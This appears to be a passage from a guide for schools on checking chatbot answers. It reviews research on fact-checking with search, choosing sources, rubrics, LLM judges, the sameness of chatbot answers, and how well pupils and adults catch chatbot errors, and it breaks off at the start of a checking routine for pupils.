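A search can also fail to find good evidence that exists. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had given each claim. The researchers measured accuracy with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, where 1 is perfect. From memory, the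 models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models rarely found relevant pages. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

The 0.90 result shows that a model can use the right document when someone provides it, and that an open search often doesn't provide it. It doesn't show that the models can judge political claims, because the evidence and the answer key both came from PolitiFact. A model could score well by repeating PolitiFact's verdict, and if that verdict was wrong, the model would still have been marked correct. By analogy, a school would do better to check answers against a chosen set of books than against whatever a search engine returns, though the study didn't test school questions.

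On some topics, search results are worse than the chatbot they would be used to check. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They turned each story into two questions, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and in July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, and every chatbot pointed out the mistake.

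On average, the chatbots corrected the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR then compared the worst failures, where a chatbot didn't challenge the story at all or where every relevant link on the first page of results repeated it. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries corrected the stories most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's usually didn't.

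The comparison isn't quite even, because a search engine passed if it returned one good link, even though a user might have clicked on a different one. NPR also checked only the central facts of each response. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses included useful context. The first objection is fair for schools, where few pupils ask about recent propaganda.

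The AI summaries are a more common concern for a tester. Google showed one for 27 of the 30 questions, so a teacher who reads only the top of the page is often comparing one language model's answer with another's. NPR also cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries weren't supported by the pages the summaries cited.

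### Choosing sources

The textbook or the official curriculum should come first. Subject specialists have usually reviewed it, and it suits the pupils' age. If it is right 99% of the time, a chatbot answer that disagrees with it has only a 4% chance of being right, so the teacher can usually settle the matter in one step. Pupils also need to know the textbook's definition for their exams, even where a specialist would prefer another. For topics the textbook doesn't cover, the next choice is the body responsible for the fact, such as the education ministry for a policy or the national statistics office for a population figure. A general web search comes last.

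A second source should have a separate origin. The teacher can check this by looking for where each page got its information and following the links back. Two pages that cite the same report count as one source, and it is better to read the report itself. If the chatbot lists the pages it used, the second source should not be on that list. An AI summary or a second chatbot may suggest where to look, but a match with either is weak evidence.

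The tester should also check the date and place a source covers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that a source can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or chosen to fit. A science book from before 2006 will list Pluto as the ninth planet. A page about prices in Sierra Leone from before July 2022 will give amounts a thousand times too high, because the country removed three zeros from its currency that month. A page about the rainy seasons in Nairobi can't confirm an answer about Freetown, which has one long rainy season instead of two.

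The language of a question can also affect the answer. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools with ten false claims that favoured China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to differences in the available sources. A teacher who reads two languages can search in both to check an answer.

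When sources conflict, the tester should record the conflict and look for another independent source. In the example at the start of this section, the chatbot had a 45% chance of being right after a mismatch. If another source, also right 80% of the time, matches the chatbot, that chance rises to 97%. If the new source matches the first source instead, the chance falls to about 2%. If all three differ, the chance is 31%, and the teacher should leave the claim out until someone can settle it.

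A written reason also lets other people correct the decision. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The test included hidden claims with known answers. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The researchers then had AI systems challenge the specialists' verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, they judged 90.9% correctly. The AI systems improved from round to round, so some of the gain came from better challenges.

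For the Dead Sea, a useful record would contain the chatbot's claim, the salinity figures for the Dead Sea and Gaet'ale Pond, the pages those figures came from and the date of the check. It should also mention that published figures for Don Juan Pond in Antarctica range from about 40% to 46%, so sources disagree about which pond is the saltiest. A teacher could then tell the class that the Dead Sea is one of the saltiest lakes, which is true whichever pond comes first.

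## Stories, lesson plans and other requests with many good answers

Many different stories would suit class one, so a tester has no reference answer for the chatbot's tale of Lily and the treasure chest. This differs from asking when James Naismith invented basketball, which the tester can check in an encyclopedia. If the tale doesn't match the search results, the chance that it is good stays the same. A teacher could write an example story to compare it with, but another good story might differ from the example as much as a bad one does.

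A high match doesn't help either, because the chatbot may have copied the story or may have used a plot and phrases that thousands of writers share. Lily's story opens with "Once upon a time, there was a little girl named Lily", which the chatbot could have written without copying. To check for copying, a teacher can put one of the story's more unusual sentences in quotation marks and search for it.

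Researchers have used this kind of search to measure originality. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested one such measure, the Creativity Index, in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. For each length L from 5 to 12, software finds every run of at least L words in the story that also appears in a huge collection of web text, then calculates the share of the story's words outside those runs. The index is the sum of the eight shares. A 100-word story with one matching run of eight words would score 0.92 for each L from 5 to 8 and 1 for each L from 9 to 12, for a total of 7.68 out of 8.

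The researchers calculated the index for 200 short stories, half by people and half by chatbots, and asked 115 people to rate them. The correlation between the index and the creativity ratings was 0.07, and it was no higher than 0.11 for any of ten other qualities, including originality. Each story had only about two ratings, which would keep the correlation well below 1 even for a perfect measure, but can't explain a figure so close to zero. The index measures identical wording, while the containment score in Sierra Leone measured shared ideas. Still, these results give a school no reason to treat overlap with the web, high or low, as a sign of a story's quality.

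### A 100-word story about girls' rights

A tester can't verify a story as a whole but can check many things about it. The training brochure for teachers in Sierra Leone, which Björkegren and colleagues reproduce, suggests asking for a 100-word story for class 3 about girls' rights, using the words play, day, say, pay and others that rhyme with them. Suppose a chatbot replied with this story:

> Fatu is eight. She likes to play football, but today she must stay at home and weigh rice. "Boys go to school. Girls do not," says Uncle Sorie. "I will not pay." "We do not have to pay," says Fatu. "School is free for girls and boys." Uncle Sorie asks the teacher. "What does the law say?" "Fatu is right," says the teacher. "Every girl may learn, and every girl may play." The next day, Fatu runs all the way to school. At break, she scores a goal. "Hooray!" they shout. Uncle Sorie shouts the loudest.

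| Check | Who or what can do it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 words long | A program | 96 words |
| Uses play, day, say and pay | A program | All four appear |
| Uses other rhyming words | A program with a pronunciation dictionary | Seven, including "stay" and "weigh" |
| Short words and sentences | A program | 6.4 words per sentence |
| Is about girls' rights | A reader | Yes: going to school and playing |
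| States only true facts | A reader with a source | "School is free" needs explaining |
| Class 3 can understand it | A reader, preferably with some pupils | Probably, though "weigh" is hard to read |
| Suits the age group and the curriculum | A reader with the syllabus | Depends on the lesson |
| The uncle's change of mind is believable | No settled answer | Some readers will find it too quick |
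| A child should correct her uncle in a class story | No settled answer | Teachers and families will differ |
| It is a good story | No settled answer | Readers will differ |

The program can misjudge a story's sounds or topic if it only matches letters. If it counts words containing "ay", it will include "says", which rhymes with "fez", and miss "weigh" and "they". If it searches for "right" to confirm the topic, it will count "Fatu is right", where the word means "correct". The school also has to decide in advance how far from 100 words a story may be.

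Reading level is harder to check. A common formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates the American school grade that a text suits:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Fatu's story has 96 words, 15 sentences and 114 syllables, which gives it a grade of 0.9, roughly the first year of primary school. But the formula would give the same grade if the words in every sentence were in reverse order, and it counts "weigh" as an easy word because it has one syllable. Its developers fitted it to the reading scores of US Navy personnel, not to those of children learning in a second language. It is best used as a warning that a text may be too hard. Lily's story for class one ends with the children making an "animal encyclopedia", and a check for long words would have caught that.

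Teachers don't reliably agree about what beginners will understand either. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) had teachers rate AI comments on essays by learners of English. The teachers' agreement on whether a comment was comprehensible, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which has the same scale as kappa), was 0.39 for upper-intermediate learners, 0.17 for intermediate learners and −0.18 for the lowest level. The quickest way to find out whether class 3 pupils understand Fatu's story is to have a few of them read it aloud and retell it.

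A person also needs to check the story's one factual claim. Sierra Leone's government stopped charging fees in its own schools in 2018, but private schools still charge them, so a teacher in a private school would have to explain the line or change it.

Written standards let reviewers check some aspects of an answer's suitability. Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials in England, has an AI lesson planner called Aila for teachers of pupils aged 5 to 16. According to *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (2025), Oak already had content guidance for its human authors, informed by the national curriculum, and added safety guidelines for the AI. A reviewer with such documents can point to the rule a lesson breaks instead of just calling it unsuitable.

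### Rubrics

For the remaining questions, many schools would use a rubric. The school chooses criteria, describes what each score means, has at least two people score the same answers separately, and compares their scores. One criterion for Fatu's story might be how it treats girls' rights, scored 0 if no right appears, 1 if a character only mentions one, and 2 if the right affects what happens. The story would get a 2, because Fatu goes to school once her uncle accepts that she has the right to.

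Training can make such scores consistent. In *Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (2025), two experienced tutors scored AI-written lessons on 17 points, after practicing together on sample lessons over several sessions until they agreed well enough. When they worked separately, their kappa was 0.72, far above what most studies of open-ended work find. Teachers new to the rubric would probably agree less.

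In other studies, raters with the same rubric still disagreed. In *Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), three language models used a nine-item rubric for American school science to score 12 science units, which came from established programmes, not from AI. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each score. The kappa between the experts was 0.49 for earth science, 0.47 for life science and 0.29 for physical science.

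In one physical science lesson, children of about eight build a sculpture that balances on a point. One expert gave the lesson 3, the top score, because the children predict, test and revise. The other thought it could turn into arts and crafts and gave it 1, because nothing in it prompts the children to use ideas such as force. More training might have brought the scores closer, but the experts disagreed about what counts as learning science, and a rubric can't settle that unless its writers choose one view.

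Rubrics are useful because they make this kind of disagreement specific. The two experts might otherwise have said only that the lesson was excellent or poor. A school can use the rubric to see which criterion they disagree on, decide what it wants from a science lesson and rewrite the rubric. It can also tell whether a new version of a chatbot has improved on one criterion and got worse on another.

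Scoring criteria measure only the qualities someone thought to list. *LLM Review* (2026) scores science fiction stories on scientific concepts, speculative logic, character depth, world-building, and ethical and philosophical themes. The list is reasonable, but it leaves out humor, and a dull story could meet every criterion.

This problem has affected lesson materials too. *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared AI systems that design learning activities. Expert teachers described differences between the systems in written comments, but their numerical ratings were inconclusive. An LLM judge using two rubrics found gaps of less than 7% of the scale, and on several criteria every system scored near the maximum. The researchers concluded that standard rubrics may not capture the quality of teaching materials. The teachers might also have overstated small differences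 in their comments, but a rubric that gives every system nearly full marks can't help a school choose between them.

Rubrics work well for minimum requirements, such as covering the right topic and suiting the age group, because a school can list those in advance. To judge overall quality, it makes sense to ask each reader for a separate mark and a comment. If readers often prefer the answer with the lower rubric total, the rubric is missing something that matters to them, and the comments should help identify it.

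Writing a rubric takes time, and chatbots can draft one. In *AI-Generated Rubric Interfaces* (2026), 25 American teachers tried this at a summer workshop. They said they rarely wrote rubrics from scratch, partly because it is hard to describe clear differences between levels. They found the AI's rubrics useful as first drafts, but some of the language was generic or wrong for the grade, and the drafts needed a lot of editing. A school that uses one chatbot to write both the stories and the rubric risks getting a rubric that favors the kind of story that chatbot writes.

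### Comparing two answers

Readers often find it easier to say which of two stories is better than to give each a score. The tester shows them two answers to the same request, hides which chatbot wrote each one, varies the order and asks which they prefer. No one has to list criteria, so readers can take qualities like humour and charm into account. But the result doesn't show why they preferred one story, or whether either is good enough to use.

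Readers also disagree a great deal about which answer is better. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 people's preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is low when nearly everyone makes the same choice and high when people split evenly. With two choices, a 24 to 1 vote has an entropy of 0.24 bits and a 13 to 12 vote has almost exactly 1. Entropy tended to be high, and for some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

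A school with three readers would not notice such a split. Suppose 60% of teachers would prefer story A. A panel of three teachers picked at random would still choose story B 35% of the time, and a panel of 25 would do so 15% of the time. It is therefore better to compare two chatbots on 50 requests, with three readers for each request, than to have many readers judge one pair of stories. It is also better to report the votes as well as the winner.

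### Panels of teachers and experts

A panel can also rate answers without a rubric. In 1982, the psychologist Teresa Amabile described the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which people who know a field independently rate a set of works using their own sense of what is creative. The researcher then checks whether they agree and averages their ratings. No one has to define creativity first, but the method takes a lot of expert time, and the average means little if the experts disagree.

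Graders can disagree often about open-ended work. In *Human or AI?* (2025), an instructor and a teaching assistant who taught the same course graded students' design work, and gave the same grade 30% to 40% of the time. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.12, which means they barely agreed more often than chance would predict. The samples were small, and the work was by students rather than a chatbot.

Averaging more ratings helps if the raters agree at least a little. If the ratings of any two teachers have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k teachers' ratings is:

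reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.3, one teacher's rating has a reliability of 0.30, the average of three teachers' ratings 0.56, and the average of ten 0.81. Three teachers may be enough to compare two chatbots over many stories, because errors in single ratings partly cancel out, but not to rank individual stories. The formula treats every disagreement as error. If half the teachers want stories with a clear moral and the other half dislike them, an average of 3 out of 5 matches neither group's opinion.

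Panels can also notice problems that a general rubric might miss. *Co-Designing Interdisciplinary Design Projects with AI* (2025) describes a comparison in which practising teachers rated lesson plans written by AI and by people. The teachers found the AI's plans efficient and well structured, but had concerns about their creativity and how well they would adapt to local needs. A well-structured plan could, for example, depend on a projector that a school doesn't own.

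A good rating from teachers doesn't guarantee that pupils will respond well. In the study of essay feedback, teachers gave an average rating of 4.12 to comments that students had liked and 3.83 to comments they had disliked, a difference that was not statistically significant. A school can instead evaluate a lesson plan by teaching the lesson and testing the pupils. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes a trial in which ChatGPT planned one group's lessons and teachers planned another's. The groups' scores on a 25-question test did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). The paper concludes that ChatGPT's plans were at least as effective, but a small trial can easily miss a real difference. A multiple-choice test is also a poor measure of whether the pupils enjoyed the lessons or learned to work together.

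### LLM judges

An LLM judge can cheaply score thousands of stories or compare them in pairs. But for creative work, checking a sample of its grades against human grades is essential.

Tutone and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.3 as a judge of their 200 stories. The human stories came from a Reddit writing forum, and the AI stories came from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, scoring each quality separately so that one score wouldn't influence the next.

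| Average rating | Stories by people | Stories by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity, rated by people | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| Creativity, rated by the LLM judge | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Value, rated by people | 2.90 | 3.08 |
| Value, rated by the LLM judge | 4.65 | 5.00 |

People saw no significant difference between the two groups on either quality. The judge gave every AI story full marks for both, so a school could not have used it to choose between the five models. Its scores for the stories by people varied more but correlated only weakly with the human ratings. Kendall's tau was 0.31 for elaboration (richness of detail), 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

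Tutone and colleagues call this a self-preference bias, but none of the stories came from a Meta model, so the judge seems to have preferred the style of AI writing in general, not its own. Translation also weakens the comparison with people. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, who could read the stories in Italian, and Google's Gemini had translated the human ones. Some may have read human stories in an AI's prose, which could have hidden differences that were clear in English, but that wouldn't explain the judge's uniform top marks.

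A judge did much better in Tan, Choy and colleagues' *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026). Models wrote stories connecting a given first sentence to a given last one. The judge consisted of three copies of GPT-4o that discussed each story, one focusing on the task, one on the story and one on the criterion. They saved notes, looked up the relevant ones at each turn, and reached a yes-or-no verdict. On 50 stories, the verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 83% of the time. The individual annotators matched that majority 75%, 75% and 87% of the time, even though their own votes counted toward it.

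The two results are compatible because the judges had different tasks. Tan and colleagues asked their judge whether a story was coherent and realistic and whether it completed the plot, and allowed only two verdicts. These questions are closer to the instructions in the table for Fatu's story than to asking whether a story is good. Tan and colleagues also warn that their judge may reject unusual but workable ideas because they don't fit familiar patterns.

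High agreement with experts can mislead when all the material is good. The experts in the study by He and colleagues accepted 87% of Gemini's scores and only 37% of Claude's. But the researchers had chosen units already known for their quality, and Gemini's average score was 2.96 out of 3. A program that gave every unit full marks might have done about as well. Before trusting an AI judge, a school should include some lesson plans it knows to be poor and check whether they get lower scores.

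Judges are also weakest on the difficult choices a school would most want help with. Jiang and colleagues found that judges' ratings matched people's less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Part of that drop is statistical, since any two sets of ratings correlate less when the answers are nearly equal. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research on stories, concludes that LLM ratings rank whole systems well but are only moderate to weak on single stories. A school could use a judge to find stories that ignore the request, but teachers should choose among the rest.

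### The same answer many times over

All these methods judge an answer alone or against one other answer, so they can miss a fault that appears only across many answers. "Time is a river" is a good metaphor, and a teacher who saw it once would have no reason to object. But if 30 pupils each ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time, and 80% of the answers use a river, about 24 pupils will hand in the same idea.

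Jiang and colleagues took 37,426 requests that people had sent to GPT-4 and used GPT-4o to pick out those with many possible good answers. The resulting dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 open-ended requests, 58% of which ask for creative content. The researchers gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, collected 50 answers per model to each request, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

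Software converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the similarity between pairs. A score of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, while unrelated answers score around 0.1. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

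The researchers call this an "Artificial Hivemind" and worry that it could make people's own thinking more uniform. If they are right, a school can't get much variety by switching between chatbots.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities need a better comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did so, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some sameness therefore remains, but less than a comparison with unrelated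 answers suggests.

Jiang and colleagues had described two visible groups of metaphors for time, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues checked 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. The rest contained many rarer ideas. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80% included a river. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other topics should produce less repetition.

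Neither study shows that chatbots repeat themselves more than people do. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and pupils without chatbots might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most of the people they paid had used a chatbot. The most useful comparison for a school is with its own pupils and teachers, whose older work it may have on file.

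A school can measure repetition without embeddings. A teacher sends the request for a story about girls' rights 20 times, each in a new conversation, and notes the main problem in each story. Suppose 12 stories are about a girl whose family keeps her at home, four are about football, two are about chores, and the last two are each about a different problem. The most common problem appears in 60% of the stories. Of the 190 pairs of stories, 73 share a problem, so two teachers who used the chatbot separately would have a 38% chance of getting stories about the same problem. That doesn't matter if one class hears one story, but it matters more if every school in a district uses the chatbot or if pupils are supposed to hand in their own ideas.

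Rewording the request can help a little. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés, or to work out what most models would write and write something else. The most effective ones cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly, and the share of answers with no clear idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The researchers didn't test whether the new metaphors were any good.

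A model can give more varied answers than another and still give worse ones. Tan and colleagues measured variety by having a model write ten possible next steps, grouping the steps that meant the same thing, and calculating the entropy of the groups. On a set of practical problems, this measure agreed moderately with people's views of which model had the broader range of ideas (kappa of 0.56). Vicuna 7B, a small, older model, scored slightly higher for variety than GPT-4o (2.19 against 2.08), but its solutions passed 22% of the checks for feasibility, safety and effectiveness, compared with 63% for GPT-4o's.

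## How well students and teachers check answers themselves

A pupil doing homework can check a chatbot's answer only with a search engine and what they already know. Experiments suggest that searching helps people notice wrong answers, but that they still believe many small errors, and that many people never search. Most of these experiments tested adults or university students, and nearly all used questions with a right answer.

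### Whether search results help

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 560 American adults. Each person saw a chatbot's answers to nine questions. Three answers were true, three contained a minor error and three a major one. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to search for themselves, starting from a prefilled query that they could change. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy and their confidence in that rating, then rated the chatbot overall, all on scales from 1 to 5.

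| Average rating | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of true answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy of answers with a minor error | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy of answers with a major error | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Confidence about true answers | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Confidence about minor errors | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Confidence about major errors | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |
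| The chatbot overall | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Fixed search results and people's own searches lowered the ratings of wrong answers by about the same amount, but only people's own searches raised those of true answers. The gap in ratings between true answers and those with a minor error was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with people's own searches.

People who had searched rated answers that contained a minor error 3.42 on average, which is on the accurate side of the scale, and they were fairly confident in those ratings. A pupil who has searched and feels sure may therefore still have missed a small error, such as a wrong date.

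People rated the chatbot lower overall when they had search results. Nahar and colleagues see this as a dilemma for developers, because helping users find errors makes the product look worse. For a school, the lower rating is a good result, because this chatbot was wrong six times out of nine.

The conditions were favourable. About 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer, which a pupil can't expect for a question about a small town or a local policy. The people in the own-search group also had to search.

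A much smaller study was less encouraging. In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong showed 15 people ChatGPT's true-or-false verdicts on 30 statements about Alzheimer's disease. The verdicts were right for 28 statements and deliberately wrong for two. People judged the verdicts first on their own and then with ten Google results beside each one. With the search results, they accepted 77% of the right verdicts, up from 70%. But they also accepted more of the wrong ones, an average of 1.47 out of two instead of 1.00.

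That increase is about seven extra mistakes in 30 judgements, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). There were only two wrong verdicts, so the increase may reflect those two statements more than how people treat wrong answers. Everyone saw the search results in the second round, so practice could also explain part of the change. The study is too small to contradict the larger experiment, but it shows that search results can leave a false belief in place.

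### Who decides to check

Outside an experiment, people decide for themselves whether to search. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 adults six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong. Every page had a web search button, participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

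Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and sixty-three never opened one. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. People were not measurably more likely to open a website when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right.

Visiting more websites didn't predict getting more questions right either. One reason is that Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions about topics where sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A quick search was therefore likely to turn up the same mistake, as with the Dead Sea.

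Opening other AI tools predicted more right answers overall. The link was significant when the first chatbot was right (p = 0.019) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.33), so a second chatbot may mostly have reassured people about answers that were already correct.

Learners did badly even when researchers paid them to find errors. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built an introductory statistics chatbot that made specific factual errors. The 177 learners could use an online textbook and search engines, and were offered a small bonus for reporting problems. They had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Some may have noticed errors without reporting them, but scores on practice problems suggest that most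 learners didn't notice. Those who met errors got 25% to 30% of the related problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners who met none.

Many had checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, and a beginner may know too little to notice a conflict. An opinion article in Education Week makes the same objection to telling pupils to doubt whatever "sounds fishy". Non-native English speakers were also less likely to report errors, which matters wherever pupils learn in a second language.

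Errors are rarer in ordinary use than in these experiments, which makes it harder to stay alert. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a mock statistics exam in which a model commented on 70 students' work. Although the model had the correct answers, 167 of its 2,389 comments (7%) contained errors. If students caught only 15% of these errors, they would miss about 142.

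Teachers are probably better at checking answers in their own subjects. *When LLMs Hallucinate* found that learners with higher scores on a mathematics pre-test were better at recognising wrong AI feedback. But people can feel familiar with a topic without knowing it well. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they knew the topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers. A geography teacher covering a biology lesson could easily do the same. There is little direct evidence about teachers. The study in Sierra Leone, for example, didn't measure how many errors its teacher raters missed.

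### Tone and trust

A conversational tone can make a false answer more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people each ask an AI assistant one health question, and the assistant always gave false information. Some people got a highly conversational version and others a plainer one. People found the conversational version more credible, even when it made an absurd claim, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

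The researchers also varied how people could check the answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could click one if they wished, and the rest had no way to check within the chatbot. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone didn't lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. Schools should therefore expect little from a warning printed under the chat box.

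Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether clicking the button would also have made people doubt true answers. The ratings Nahar and colleagues collected are more reassuring, since searching lowered people's trust in wrong answers but not in right ones.

Yazan and colleagues also tested a warm chatbot, which used emojis and began each answer with "Amazing question!" It roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030), and it raised agreement with right answers almost as much (p = 0.057). The researchers conclude that warmth increases overreliance, but it seems to have made people more agreeable in general. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions they got right.

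Developers can also change how long answers are and whether they express uncertainty. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that shorter answers helped learners notice errors in logic but didn't lead them to consult other sources. When a chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A chatbot that always hedges gives learners no clue about which answers to check.

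### Following the chatbot in quizzes and exercises

In real courses, students reject some chatbot answers but also accept some wrong ones. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied 315 conversations that 182 university students had with ChatGPT during science, mathematics, economics and public health quizzes in late 2023. The table is based on their counts.

| ChatGPT's answer | Conversations | Student followed it | Final answer right after following it |
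|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 |
| Right but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 |

Students in a study by Zheng and colleagues followed ChatGPT's wrong answers nearly as often as its right and relevant ones, and chance could explain the difference of eight percentage points. They were much better at ignoring answers that didn't address their question, and they could recognise those without knowing the subject. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the students relied little on ChatGPT, partly because it was new to them.

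Oddly, 17 of the 30 students who followed a wrong answer ended up with the right one. Some may have corrected the mistake themselves. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because GPT-4o decided which answers were wrong and whether students had followed them. It matched human labels more than 85% of the time, but the comparison covered fewer than 30 conversations. The table also shows that half the students who followed a right answer from the chatbot still got the quiz question wrong.

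Whether a chatbot's answers help or harm students may depend on how much they already know. Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, tested master's students in two courses, 36 in data visualisation and 34 in computer vision. Each student took the same multiple-choice test twice. One group in each course first took it alone, then took it again while seeing GPT-4o's answers and explanations.

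In the data visualisation course, GPT-4o scored 18 out of 20, better than most students. Seven of the 11 students who saw its answers improved, and two got worse. In the computer vision course, GPT-4o scored 27 out of 32, and all nine students who saw its answers had already scored higher. None improved, and two got worse. In both courses, the students' answers moved closer to GPT-4o's, which would help only when GPT-4o was more accurate than they were. But the groups were very small, and the researchers found no conclusive effect in either course.

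### Teaching pupils to check

A short lesson can change how pupils treat a chatbot's answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. Two days later, all 116 used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a question to ask it for each problem, but half of these questions left out important information. When pupils used one of these vague questions, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for those who hadn't. The workshop group's final scores were also modestly higher.

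Which classes attended the workshop depended on the timetable, so they may have differed from the other classes from the start. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts against outside sources. A follow-up question can improve an incomplete answer, but the reply comes from the same chatbot and may repeat its mistake.

The best-known way of teaching pupils to use outside sources is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what others say about it. An article in Education Week explains that professional fact-checkers work this way. Someone who studied only the website of ILSI, a nutrition research group, would not learn that the food company Mars had cut ties with it over "advocacy-led studies", but a quick search in a new tab could reveal this. Students seldom read laterally without being taught, though the article reports that they can learn to.

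Checking a chatbot's answer takes a slightly different approach, because the answer often has no author or publisher to look up. *Evaluate GenAI output*, a guide from California State University, Northridge, recommends treating the answer like a text that gives no sources and looking for human-made sources on the same point. Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* offers a 60-minute lesson on lateral reading, and Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* has pupils investigate a chatbot's claims. Laflen's *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts* (2026) argues that the existing skill also applies to chatbot answers.

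Lessons in lateral reading could plausibly help pupils catch more of a chatbot's errors, but no published classroom trial seems to have tested this. Recent research such as *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026) examines how students reason about digital sources during these lessons.

### A routine for a pupil

For example, in one question Yazan and colleagues used, a pupil asks which animals, apart from primates, were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot says Asian elephants, but the right answer is bottlenose dolphins.

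1. Decide whether the request has a single right answer. This one does. A pupil who had asked for a poem about elephants could stop here, apart from checking any facts in it.
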